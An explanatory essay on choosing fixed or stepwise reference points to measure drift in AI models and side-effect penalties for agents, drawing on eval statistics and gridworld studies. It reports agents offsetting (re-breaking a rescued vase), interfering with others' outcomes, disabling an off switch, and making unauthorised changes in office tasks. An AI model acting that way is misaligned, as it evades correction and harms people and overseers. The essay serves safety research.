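# Fixed and stepwise reference points for measuring how far an agent has changed

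## Two reference points and how small changes add up

AI systems keep changing after release because developers retrain them, operators edit their instructions, and some agents now rewrite their own instructions. Measuring how much a system has changed requires an earlier state to compare it with. The two obvious choices are the original version and the version just before the latest change. These comparisons can give very different answers, and the gap between them can widen with every change. The same choice comes up when measuring how much an agent has changed its surroundings.

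Suppose a language model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Its developer updates it every few weeks, and each update lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point. The developer rejects any update that scores more than one point below the previous version. The first update passes at 79.5%, and the second passes at 79%. After twenty updates, all of which pass, the score is 70%. If the developer had compared each update with the original model instead, the same limit would have ruled out the third update, which brought the total loss to 1.5 points.

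Those figures treat the scores as exact, but real scores never are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error is roughly how far a measured score typically lies from the score on the whole pool. For a share p of n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.3 points for 80% of 1,000. When two versions answer separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), about 1.8 points here. A half-point change is only 0.3 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance, while the ten-point change from the first version to the last is about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

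So the stepwise check is close to useless as a detector. A developer who applied the one-point rule to raw scores would reject nearly three in ten updates that changed nothing, and nearly four in ten that truly lowered performance by half a point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) follows a common convention and sets the smallest reliably detectable change at 2.8 standard errors, which a test will catch 80% of the time. By this standard, the smallest loss that 1,000 questions can reveal is about five points. A developer who compares each version with the original can therefore detect the decline around the eleventh update, while one who compares it with the previous version would need to test each version on roughly 100,000 questions.

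Giving both versions the same questions helps, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models this way and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about that of a single score. That would cut the 100,000 questions to 50,000. Averaging several answers to each question also helps. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the two techniques together reduce the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Both techniques are worth using, but they don't fix the rule. A developer who could measure a loss of half a point perfectly would still approve the update, because the loss is less than one point.

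### The terms

A *fixed reference* is an original state or version that stays unchanged and is compared with every later one. A *stepwise reference* is the state or version just before the latest change, so it moves each time the developer accepts an update. *Re-anchoring* means deliberately replacing a fixed reference with a newer one. For example, after the tenth update, the developer might review the whole record, decide that 75% is good enough, and make that version the new original. An *absolute limit* doesn't depend on any earlier version. A limit of "never below 75%" would have stopped the eleventh update.

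Any comparison with an earlier version also needs a *deviation measure*, the rule that turns two versions or states into a number, and a *margin*, the largest worsening allowed. In the example, the measure is subtraction and the margin is one point. The reference and the measure are separate choices. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of proposals for AI agents that disturb the world as little as possible, treats them as two problems, each with its own difficulties.

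A single rule can also use both kinds of reference. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a test for modifications that an agent makes to itself. A candidate must beat the current version by a set amount on at least one thing it is meant to improve. It also must not fall more than a set margin below a fixed reference on any ability the agent has to keep. Replacing that reference requires a bridge test, which compares the new reference directly with the old one. It makes sense to measure progress from where the agent is now and losses from where it started.

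Kaplan's measurements show how much the choice of reference point matters. Kaplan fine-tuned one copy of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on correct medical advice and another on subtly harmful medical advice. The unmodified model refused 87% of clearly harmful requests, the copy trained on correct advice 79%, and the copy trained on harmful advice 62%. The drop for the harmful copy is 25 points when measured from the unmodified model and 16 when measured from the copy trained on correct advice. Kaplan's main comparisons use the copy trained on correct advice, because that separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. A hospital that wants to know whether its customised model is still as careful as the original would want the 25-point figure. Both figures are rough, since this part of the test has only 35 questions.

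### Displacement and path length

The original version is x₀, the version after one update is x₁, and so on up to the current version, xₙ. The deviation between two versions x and y is d(x, y). *Displacement* is the deviation between the original version and the current one, d(x₀, xₙ). *Path length* is the sum of the deviations at each update, d(x₀, x₁) + d(x₁, x₂) + … + d(xₙ₋₁, xₙ). In the twenty-update example, both are ten points because every update goes in the same direction.

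Many deviation measures obey the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), which means that the direct route from x to z is never longer than the route through a third point y. For such measures, path length can never be smaller than displacement. The distance from x₀ to x₂ is at most the sum of the first two steps. The distance from x₀ to x₃ is at most the distance from x₀ to x₂ plus the third step, so it is at most the sum of the first three steps. Continuing this way to xₙ shows that the displacement is at most the sum of all the steps, which is the path length.

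If no step exceeds a margin m, then n steps cannot move the system further than n × m. A stepwise check therefore limits the total change, but the limit gets looser with every update. With a one-point margin, a model can lose twenty points over twenty updates, and a model that starts at 80% accuracy can be getting every question wrong after eighty.

Some measures violate the triangle inequality, so even a careful sum of the steps can understate the total change. With squared difference, for example, twenty half-point steps score 0.25 each and total 5, while the direct comparison scores 10², or 100. KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a language model in training has moved from its starting point, also violates the inequality. So does a pass-or-fail check, if treated as a measure, because it scores every loss within the margin as zero, and twenty such losses still total zero however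 large the combined loss is.

Comparing each version of an agent with the previous one hides slow drift only if someone checks each step against a limit and then forgets it. If they keep the step sizes and add them up, they can see the drift, because twenty half-point steps make ten points. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, uses the term "compositional drift" for updates that are each reasonable but together change an agent's behaviour in a way nobody authorised. Tallam defines drift as a weighted distance between the agent's states at two dates, which makes it a displacement, and leaves open which date to start from. Fisheries scientists call the human version of this problem the shifting baseline. Daniel Pauly described experts who judged badly depleted fish stocks against the stocks they remembered from the start of their own careers.

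Factories have faced the same problem for decades. The standard tool for monitoring a production process, the Shewhart chart, checks each measurement separately and raises an alarm when one is more than three standard deviations from the target. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the deviations. At each measurement it adds the new deviation, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average wait before an alarm. When the process has shifted by one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes 44 measurements and the CUSUM about 10. When it has shifted by half a standard deviation, they take 155 and 38. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one in 465 measurements against one in 370. The Shewhart chart is faster only for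 large, sudden shifts, so many factories use both. Both charts measure from the same fixed target, so the CUSUM detects small shifts sooner only because it accumulates past deviations.

Adding up the steps can also help separate the causes of change. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) studies a learning system whose actions alter the data it learns from. The paper adds up how far the data's distribution moves at each step, and uses the triangle inequality to split each step into the movement that would have happened anyway and the movement the learner caused. The sum of both parts is a "drift budget".

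### When the sum is too large

One source of error in a running total is noise. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) considers a team that benchmarks each new version of a program against only the version before it and sums the differences to compare versions further apart. The sum is right on average, but each comparison adds its own measurement error. In the twenty-update example, if each of the twenty comparisons uses fresh questions for both versions, the summed loss has a standard error of more than eight points. A ten-point decline is then little more than one standard error, compared with five in a direct comparison.

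Ignoring the plus and minus signs makes the problem worse because errors then never cancel. Two tests of the same model on separate sets of 1,000 questions differ by 1.4 points on average, so twenty updates that changed nothing would add up to a path length of about 28 points. Kaplan checked for this kind of error by sampling every model twice. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points.

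Real changes can cancel as well. Suppose updates alternate between gaining two points and losing two. After twenty updates, the path length is 40 points and the displacement is zero. A developer who had capped path length at ten points would have stopped at the sixth update, even though the model had never been more than two points from where it began.

A chained price index measures inflation from each period to the next and multiplies the results together. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives an example from Gregory Kurtzon. Two goods take equal shares of spending, and each one's price alternates between $1 and $2, one rising as the other falls. In every period one price doubles and the other halves. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so a simple index shows 25% inflation. After twenty periods, the chained index shows an 87-fold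 rise, even though both prices are back where they started.

Statisticians test for this fault by adding the original prices to the end of the series as an artificial last period and checking whether the chained index returns to one. The Bureau applied tests of this kind to its own chained index for 1999 to 2017 and estimated that drift added only 0.11 percent to measured price change. A cruder formula, chained monthly over the same data, drifted substantially. Chaining can therefore work well over many links, but a lot depends on the formula.

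For a quantity like test accuracy, the simplest way to handle changes that cancel is to keep their signs when adding them. The sum (x₁ − x₀) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) then equals xₙ − x₀, since every term in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Naiff and Goel describe an impact penalty of this kind, applied at each step to the change in the agent's distance from a baseline. Over a whole run, the total depends only on where the agent ends up. A signed stepwise sum that discards nothing therefore gives the same result as a fixed reference point, and it also misses changes that are later reversed. If a model's accuracy drops ten points for three months and then recovers, the total is zero, even though people who used it during those months got more wrong answers.

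### What a fixed reference costs

Suppose each of the twenty updates had gained half a point, so that the model finished at 90%. A *two-sided* measure takes the absolute difference from the original, so |90 − 80| and |70 − 80| are both ten points. A developer who limits two-sided deviation from a fixed original to five points will block both the improved model and the degraded one. The rule becomes more obstructive each month that the model keeps improving.

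A *one-sided* measure counts only worsening. For accuracy it would be max(0, 80 − new score), which gives zero for the improved model and ten for the ruined one. This allows for growth and is the better choice for accuracy. But someone has to decide which direction is worse, and that judgment is contested for much of what people want to know about an AI system. One of Kaplan's tests measures whether a model accepts being stopped or modified. The model may accept, refuse, or accept on conditions. Kaplan counts the conditional answers as misaligned and acknowledges that the categories rest on judgment. Someone who thought a model should object to an unlawful order might have scored some of those answers as aligned, and the same change in behaviour would then have counted as an improvement.

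Naiff and Goel compare two penalties based on what an agent can still bring about after it acts. One counts only lost abilities. The other takes the absolute value of the change, so it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. A designer who worries about agents accumulating power has a reason to prefer the two-sided penalty, despite the obstruction it causes.

A fixed reference also goes out of date. Shoppers switch from steak to chicken when steak gets expensive, so after some years a price index with a fixed basket no longer reflects what people buy. That is why the Bureau built a chained index. Software has the same problem. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* warns that two distant versions of a program may differ too much for a like-for-like comparison, for instance because one has started caching data on disk.

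People who test optimisation software usually measure it against the best solution found so far to each problem. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) compares using a frozen list of those solutions with using one updated after the tests. A frozen list keeps old and new scores comparable, but a program that beats the list gets a negative gap, and someone has to find out whether that reflects a real advance, a stale entry or a bug. An updated list gives the cleanest comparison of the programs being tested. The paper concludes that "neither policy dominates", which seems right.

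A fixed reference also has to be a version that still runs. A saved score is a poor substitute because the test itself can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked at votes by people who compare the answers of two models and can mark both as bad. Of eighteen models that had not changed, seventeen drew significantly more "both are bad" votes over time, with an average rise of 1.4 points a month. At that rate, a developer who relied on a year-old score would see a decline of nearly 17 points in a model that had not changed. Subtracting the trend found in votes on other unchanged models over the same months cut the average rise to 0.19 points. For software agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends rerunning at least part of the old baseline alongside each candidate and, if the old release now fails as well, holding the new one back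 until someone knows why. When the tests themselves need replacing, it recommends a period of overlap before the team sets a new baseline, which is a careful form of re-anchoring.

### The agent and its surroundings

"How much has it changed?" can be a question about the agent or about its effect on the world, and the two answers can differ. A robot whose program never changes can still empty a warehouse one box at a time. An agent can also change a great deal while hardly any of the change shows under its usual settings. Kaplan trained a model on advice that was three-quarters harmful. Under its usual settings, where it reasoned before answering, its answers about self-interest were 1.2 points from the comparison copy's, well within the noise. With the reasoning switched off, the same model was 30 points worse.

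Side-effect penalties in small simulated worlds measure changes to the agent's surroundings, and the loopholes in the stepwise version of those penalties also involve the surroundings. Developers look at change in the agent itself when they keep a language model close to a reference during training, check a new version of a deployed model, decide whether a model needs new tests for severe risks, or try to control an agent that edits its own instructions. The regulation of medicines and medical devices is similar to this second group because a regulator compares a product with an earlier one, although the evidence comes from what happens to patients.

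The main difference for choosing a reference point is that a stored copy of a model stays the same, while the world changes even if the agent does nothing, as other people act, things decay, and the weather changes. Measuring against a snapshot of the world from the day an agent started work would attribute all of these changes to the agent. Researchers who study side effects have therefore considered comparisons with hypothetical worlds, such as one where the agent had done nothing since it began, or one where it had skipped only its last action.

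## Side-effect penalties in small simulated worlds

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it does, so the agent has no reason to protect anything the reward leaves out. If a robot is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, it will knock the vase over. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also need one for lamps, cables and everything else in the room. An *impact penalty* is meant to cover all of these at once by reducing the agent's reward for any difference between the actual world and some baseline.

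Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a deviation measure, and tested the combinations. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the next state, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at that time, and d is the deviation measure. The weight β scales the penalty for deviation and allows for necessary damage. Breaking eggs is irreversible, so a ban on all irreversible acts would prevent an agent from making an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the small gain from walking through it.

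### The three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, but had taken all its earlier actions.

The stepwise inaction baseline differs from the previous state whenever something in the world changes by itself. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right at every step. The dish was on square 4, the agent took a step somewhere else, and the dish is now on square 5. A comparison with the previous state, in which the dish is on square 4, would penalize the agent for the belt's movement. In the stepwise inaction baseline the dish is on square 5, because the belt would have moved anyway, so the agent receives no penalty.

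"Doing nothing" needs a definition too. In earlier work on low-impact AI, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took it to mean that nobody ever switches the system on. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a special action that has the same effect as turning it off for one step. This works on a grid, but Krakovna acknowledged in an interview on the podcast AXRP that inaction is much less well defined in the real world.

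### The deviation measures

All three measures in the experiments depend on what the agent could still bring about. Two of them use *reachability*, which scores how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps taken to reach the state, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. The discount γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state five steps away scores about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ = 1, known as undiscounted reachability, the number of steps doesn't matter, and the score is the probability of ever reaching the state.

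*Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline state s′:

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

*Relative reachability* looks at every state x in the world, and averages how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline:

d = average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

*Attainable utility* replaces states with goals. For each of a set of reward functions, V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards if that function were its goal:

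d = average over goals of |V(s′) − V(s)|

As written here, relative reachability is one-sided and attainable utility is two-sided, but Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in both forms.

They also use a world with two vases to show why the choice of measure matters. At the start, the agent can reach all four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. After it breaks one vase it can reach only two, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/2. After it breaks both it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in either case because the agent can't get back to the start, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

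### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues ran the experiments in three small grids. They used tabular Q-learning, a simple method in which the agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and corrects it with experience. The agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. A perfect simulator showed what each world would have been like if the agent had done nothing. The experiments compared 24 penalties, which combined three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measures. The results were averaged over 20 random seeds and rescaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

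For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of the penalty's weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best score on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This test is generous, because a penalty fails only if it fails at all eight weights. Passing shows only that the penalty works at some weight, and a designer in an unfamiliar world would have no hidden score for finding that weight.

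In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it steps into the dish's square and knocks the sushi off the belt. Without a side-effect penalty, it scored 0.8 because it left the sushi alone most of the time.

Relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. At the start, many possible states include the sushi. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach those states, and it receives a penalty at every step until the episode ends, although it did not cause the loss. The agent can avoid this penalty by taking the sushi away, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. With either of the other baselines, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent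 receives no penalty for the meal and has no reason to prevent it. All the penalties using those baselines scored close to 1.

Unreachability passed even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the penalty could not affect the agent's choice. Whatever the agent does, it can't return both the dish to the beginning of the belt and itself to its first square, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. Krakovna described this on AXRP as an artefact of the grid.

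In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone. Without a side-effect penalty, it nearly always did so, scoring 0.98. The starting-state baseline caused no problem here because the vase was whole at the start.

With the inaction baseline, the agent collects its 50 points for saving the vase, then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. This behavior is called *offsetting*. In the comparison world, nobody touches the vase and it breaks. While the vase is whole in the real world, states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, and with discounting this adds a penalty. If breaking the vase would take five steps, such a state scores 0.95 instead of 1. The agent is penalized for that small difference at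 every remaining step. Letting the vase break ends the penalty because the real world then matches the comparison world, and the agent keeps its points. Lowering β doesn't help, because once the reward is safe any recurring penalty is worse than none, and moving has no penalty in this world.

The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, at the step when the agent makes it. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, the result is compared with a world where the agent waited and the vase stayed on, so the agent may receive a penalty. At the next step, the comparison starts with the vase already safe, so doing nothing brings no penalty. Putting the vase back would be a new change with its own penalty, since the version in these experiments also accounts for delayed effects. All eight measures passed with this baseline.

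Some measures also passed with the plain inaction baseline. Undiscounted reachability ignores the number of steps needed to reach a state, and an agent with a whole vase can still reach every state with a broken one. One-sided relative reachability penalizes only lost reachability, so rescuing the vase incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. Undiscounted unreachability passed for the same reason. The two-sided version of relative reachability failed because it also penalizes the extra options that a whole vase provides. One-sided attainable utility avoided offsetting only some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that hadn't converged.

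In the Box world, nothing moves by itself. A box blocks the way to the goal, which is worth 50 points, and each move loses the agent one point. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent without a penalty took the short route and scored 0, as did every agent with an unreachability penalty, whatever the baseline. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting position. The unreachability penalty is therefore the same for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one whatever the penalty's weight. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with all three baselines, because a box in the corner rules out far more states and goals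 than a box pushed right.

The table gives the results for three of the eight measures. Two-sided attainable utility had the same results as discounted relative reachability.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability, discounted | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
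| Relative reachability, discounted | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted and one-sided | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted and one-sided | Inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |
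| Relative reachability, undiscounted and one-sided | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A designer can use the plain inaction baseline with undiscounted, one-sided relative reachability, but this measure penalizes only irreversible changes. An agent could pile all the furniture in one corner of a room without penalty, as long as it could put everything back.

### How far the results hold up

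*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility and the stepwise inaction baseline, and found the same pattern in agents that plan nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. The agent with the stepwise baseline behaved well in all five test worlds. With the starting-state baseline, it blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. The vase world came from Krakovna's group, so only the pallet world is a new test.

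Another of the five worlds has an off switch that will end the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. An agent penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, because staying on didn't reduce its abilities. An agent penalized for both gains and losses left the switch alone, which supports penalizing gains too. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference with the inaction baseline. The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline, where Turner's agent disabled the switch and Krakovna's agents didn't. Turner's agent also left it alone once the penalty weight exceeded 1, so the weight may explain the different results.

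The Vase result is weaker evidence against the inaction baseline than it looks, because the reward in that world is badly designed. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt but none for keeping it whole. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward, until she changed the layout so that it couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back. If the agent were rewarded at every step while the vase was whole, it would lose reward by breaking the vase and would no longer have an incentive to offset. Krakovna has since come to prefer the plain inaction baseline, partly because an agent should undo some of its own effects.

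Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted that better rewards would be enough. If an agent found a cure for cancer, many people would live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. All of this would be a deviation from the inaction baseline, the world in which the agent stayed idle. To stop the agent from offsetting these effects, the designers would have to write the good consequences of a cure into the reward, and nobody could list them all. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said she didn't have a good answer. This is a serious problem for the inaction baseline, since the most useful things an agent could do would also change the world the most.

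### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points by creating or removing patterns of cells, and it can easily wreck fragile green patterns unrelated to its task. Some levels also contain spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

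Randomness is a problem for the inaction baseline because doing nothing can lead to many different states. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore measure side effects against a sample of those states. They run the level without the agent for as long as the agent played, then sample the next 1,000 states. They also sample 1,000 states after the agent's run ends, and measure how far apart the average patterns of cells are in the two samples. Even if the agent never touches a yellow cell, the score for yellow cells is about 0.1.

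Averages can mislead, though. Krakovna gave AXRP the example of a person who has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person was going to come, the agent should leave the sushi for them, and if not, the agent still shouldn't destroy it. The outcome should be compared with what would have happened on that particular day. A simulator can replay the same random numbers with the agent idle, but she didn't see how to do this in the real world.

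For training, Wainwright and Eckersley used a starting-state baseline, which doesn't require the agent to have a simulator. The agent lost a fixed amount of reward whenever a cell changed from its starting value, and regained it if the cell returned to that value. As they expected, this worked poorly in changing levels. In removal levels without spawners, a moderate penalty reduced damage to the green patterns from 0.27 to 0.19, while task performance fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. In removal levels with spawners, even half that penalty raised the disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91, and the average level took 988 steps instead of 131. When they could, the agents destroyed the spawners to stop them from making new cells, which is the sushi problem again in a world with billions of states. A penalty three times as large brought the disturbance back down to 0.11, but only because the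 agents had almost stopped working, with a task score of 0.01.

An agent can do without a simulator if it uses the stepwise baseline. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) had a SafeLife agent learn to estimate Q(s, a), how well it could do at an auxiliary goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty is proportional to |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|, where ∅ means doing nothing. Both estimates start from the present state, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the world would be like if it had never acted. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects.

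In levels with spawners, the agent with the stepwise penalty caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. Agents with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward there and wandered erratically. In two of the three kinds of level without spawners, the starting-state penalty prevented more damage than the stepwise penalty, though its agents usually earned less reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the deviation measures also differed. The starting-state penalty counted changed cells, while the stepwise penalty used attainable utility. Counting changed cells is also close to how the researchers scored side effects, which gave the starting-state agents an advantage in levels where nothing moved by itself.

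### Baselines in work since 2025

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) considered all three baselines and chose stepwise inaction so that an agent would not be penalized repeatedly for a single action. In their gridworlds, the agent can smash large water vats to shorten its route, and in some of them a person is trapped inside a vat. An action's penalty is how much it reduces, on average, what the agent could achieve on a set of random goals, compared with doing nothing. In the simplest world, the penalty raised the share of vats left whole from 4% to more than 99%.

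In a similar world with a trapped person, an agent without the penalty smashed the vat to get through and accidentally freed the person in 99% of episodes. With the same penalty as before, the agent went round the vat and almost never rescued the person. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward for helping others, which brought the rescue rate back above 99%. A stepwise inaction baseline never penalises doing nothing, however bad the outcome, so any incentive to act has to come from something other than the penalty.

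Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes an attainable-utility penalty among five objectives for an agent that people can correct and shut down. In the one-round version, Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the state as it is, and compares what the agent expects after acting with what it believed before, so the reference point is the previous state. This works if only the agent and its overseer can change anything. If the agent were next to a moving conveyor belt, the measure would also penalize it for changes the belt caused.

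*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes a world without the agent's actions as a common baseline in research on side effects. Tests of language-model agents can instead compare the agent's changes with those the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, without using a do-nothing world. Each task comes with a list of authorised changes, and a program flags any change the agent made that is neither on the list nor routine bookkeeping. Across 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

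A list like this is an absolute limit, and it avoids both of the failures that Krakovna and colleagues found. An agent gains nothing by interfering with other people's changes, because the program checks only the agent's own. Offsetting doesn't help the agent either, because an unauthorised email stays on the record whatever it does next. But someone has to write out the permissions for every task, the kind of work impact penalties were meant to save.

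## What the stepwise penalty lets through

The developer in the twenty-update example approved a long decline because each loss was too small to reject. In a world that changes only when the agent acts, an agent with a stepwise penalty can't reduce its total penalty by wrecking a room in small steps, because the small penalties add up to at least as much as the penalty for wrecking it all at once.

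### Why small steps don't help

In such a world, doing nothing leaves everything as it was, so the stepwise inaction baseline is simply the previous state. Let Rₜ(x) be the reachability of some state x from wherever the agent is after step t. Relative reachability penalizes step t for any drop in Rₜ(x), averaged over every x. For a single x, the penalties over n steps come to

Σ max(Rₜ₋₁(x) − Rₜ(x), 0) ≥ Σ (Rₜ₋₁(x) − Rₜ(x)) = R₀(x) − Rₙ(x)

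The inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zeros can't lower a sum. The equality holds because the middle terms cancel. The sum on the left can't be negative, so it is at least max(R₀(x) − Rₙ(x), 0). Averaging over every x shows that the stepwise penalties add up to at least the deviation of the final state from the starting state.

In the world with two vases, the stepwise penalty for breaking the first is 1/2. Breaking the second reduces the reachable states from two of the four to one, which adds 1/4. The total is 3/4, the same as the starting-state penalty for two broken vases. With undiscounted reachability and no chance events, the two totals always match, because a step never makes new states reachable. With discounting, the stepwise total can be larger, because an agent that walks away from a place is penalized slightly for the extra distance, and that penalty isn't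 removed when it walks back.

Agents usually multiply a penalty at step t by γᵗ, so later damage is penalized less, but this would also happen with a starting-state baseline. Since γᵗ is never smaller than γⁿ, the weighted stepwise penalties still total at least γⁿ times the final deviation, which is what a single penalty at the final step n would be.

All this depends on the penalty applying to every step, however small. A rule that allowed any step below some limit would bring back the problem from the twenty updates.

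### Effects already under way

The argument fails once the world can change by itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole. When it hits the ground, the stepwise comparison starts from a moment when the vase was already falling, so the vase breaks in the comparison world too. The agent's world therefore never contains a broken vase at a step when the comparison world contains a whole one.

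If nobody could catch the vase, a reachability measure would register some of the loss at once, because the agent could no longer recover it intact. The conveyor belt that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018 is a clearer example. An agent that puts a vase on the belt can still take it off again, so it has lost nothing yet. By the time the agent can no longer save the vase, the fall is part of the default outcome, so the stepwise penalty doesn't count it.

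The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The penalty compares two of these predictions, one starting from the current state and one from the stepwise baseline. If V(s) is the value of a state, such as the reachability of some other state from it, the rollout value is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · (V(s) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s if the agent does nothing. Suppose the vase will fall off the belt k steps from now, and V is 1 while the agent can still have a whole vase and 0 afterwards. The rollout value is 1 − γᵏ with the vase on the belt and 1 if the agent had left it alone, so the penalty for putting it there is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 if the vase falls after two steps, 0.37 after a hundred and less than 0.01 after five hundred, so slow damage still gets only a small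 penalty. In a world that doesn't change on its own, every state in the rollout is the same, so RV equals V and the earlier derivation still holds.

Turner's group compares the two predictions at a single future date, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens later. Their experiments still show that rollouts matter. Without rollouts, an agent using the stepwise baseline behaved well in four of the five worlds, but in the fifth it disabled its off switch unless the penalty weight exceeded 1. Turner's group attributed this failure to delayed effects.

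Some recent work does not use rollouts. The penalty that Tong and colleagues used in 2025 covers only one step ahead, so an agent that set a vase moving towards a drop would receive only a small penalty as long as it could still catch the vase.

### The open door and the red light

Rollouts don't cover every delayed effect. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

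When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty. If it then walks on, the vase breaks, but there is no further penalty because the vase would also have broken if the agent had stood still. If it closes the door first, the vase survives, but the agent has used up a step and the earlier penalty remains. A two-sided measure would even penalize it again, because the vase is whole but would be broken in the comparison world. The stepwise penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to close the door. The plain inaction baseline does, because it compares the outcome with a world where the agent never left home and the vase is whole.

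Krakovna's other example is a car on a straight road. The agent gets its reward at the far end, so it has to accelerate, and the car then keeps moving at constant speed unless the agent does something. On the way, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout predicts the collision when the agent accelerates, and the agent is penalized for it then. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving on brings no further penalty, while stopping probably would.

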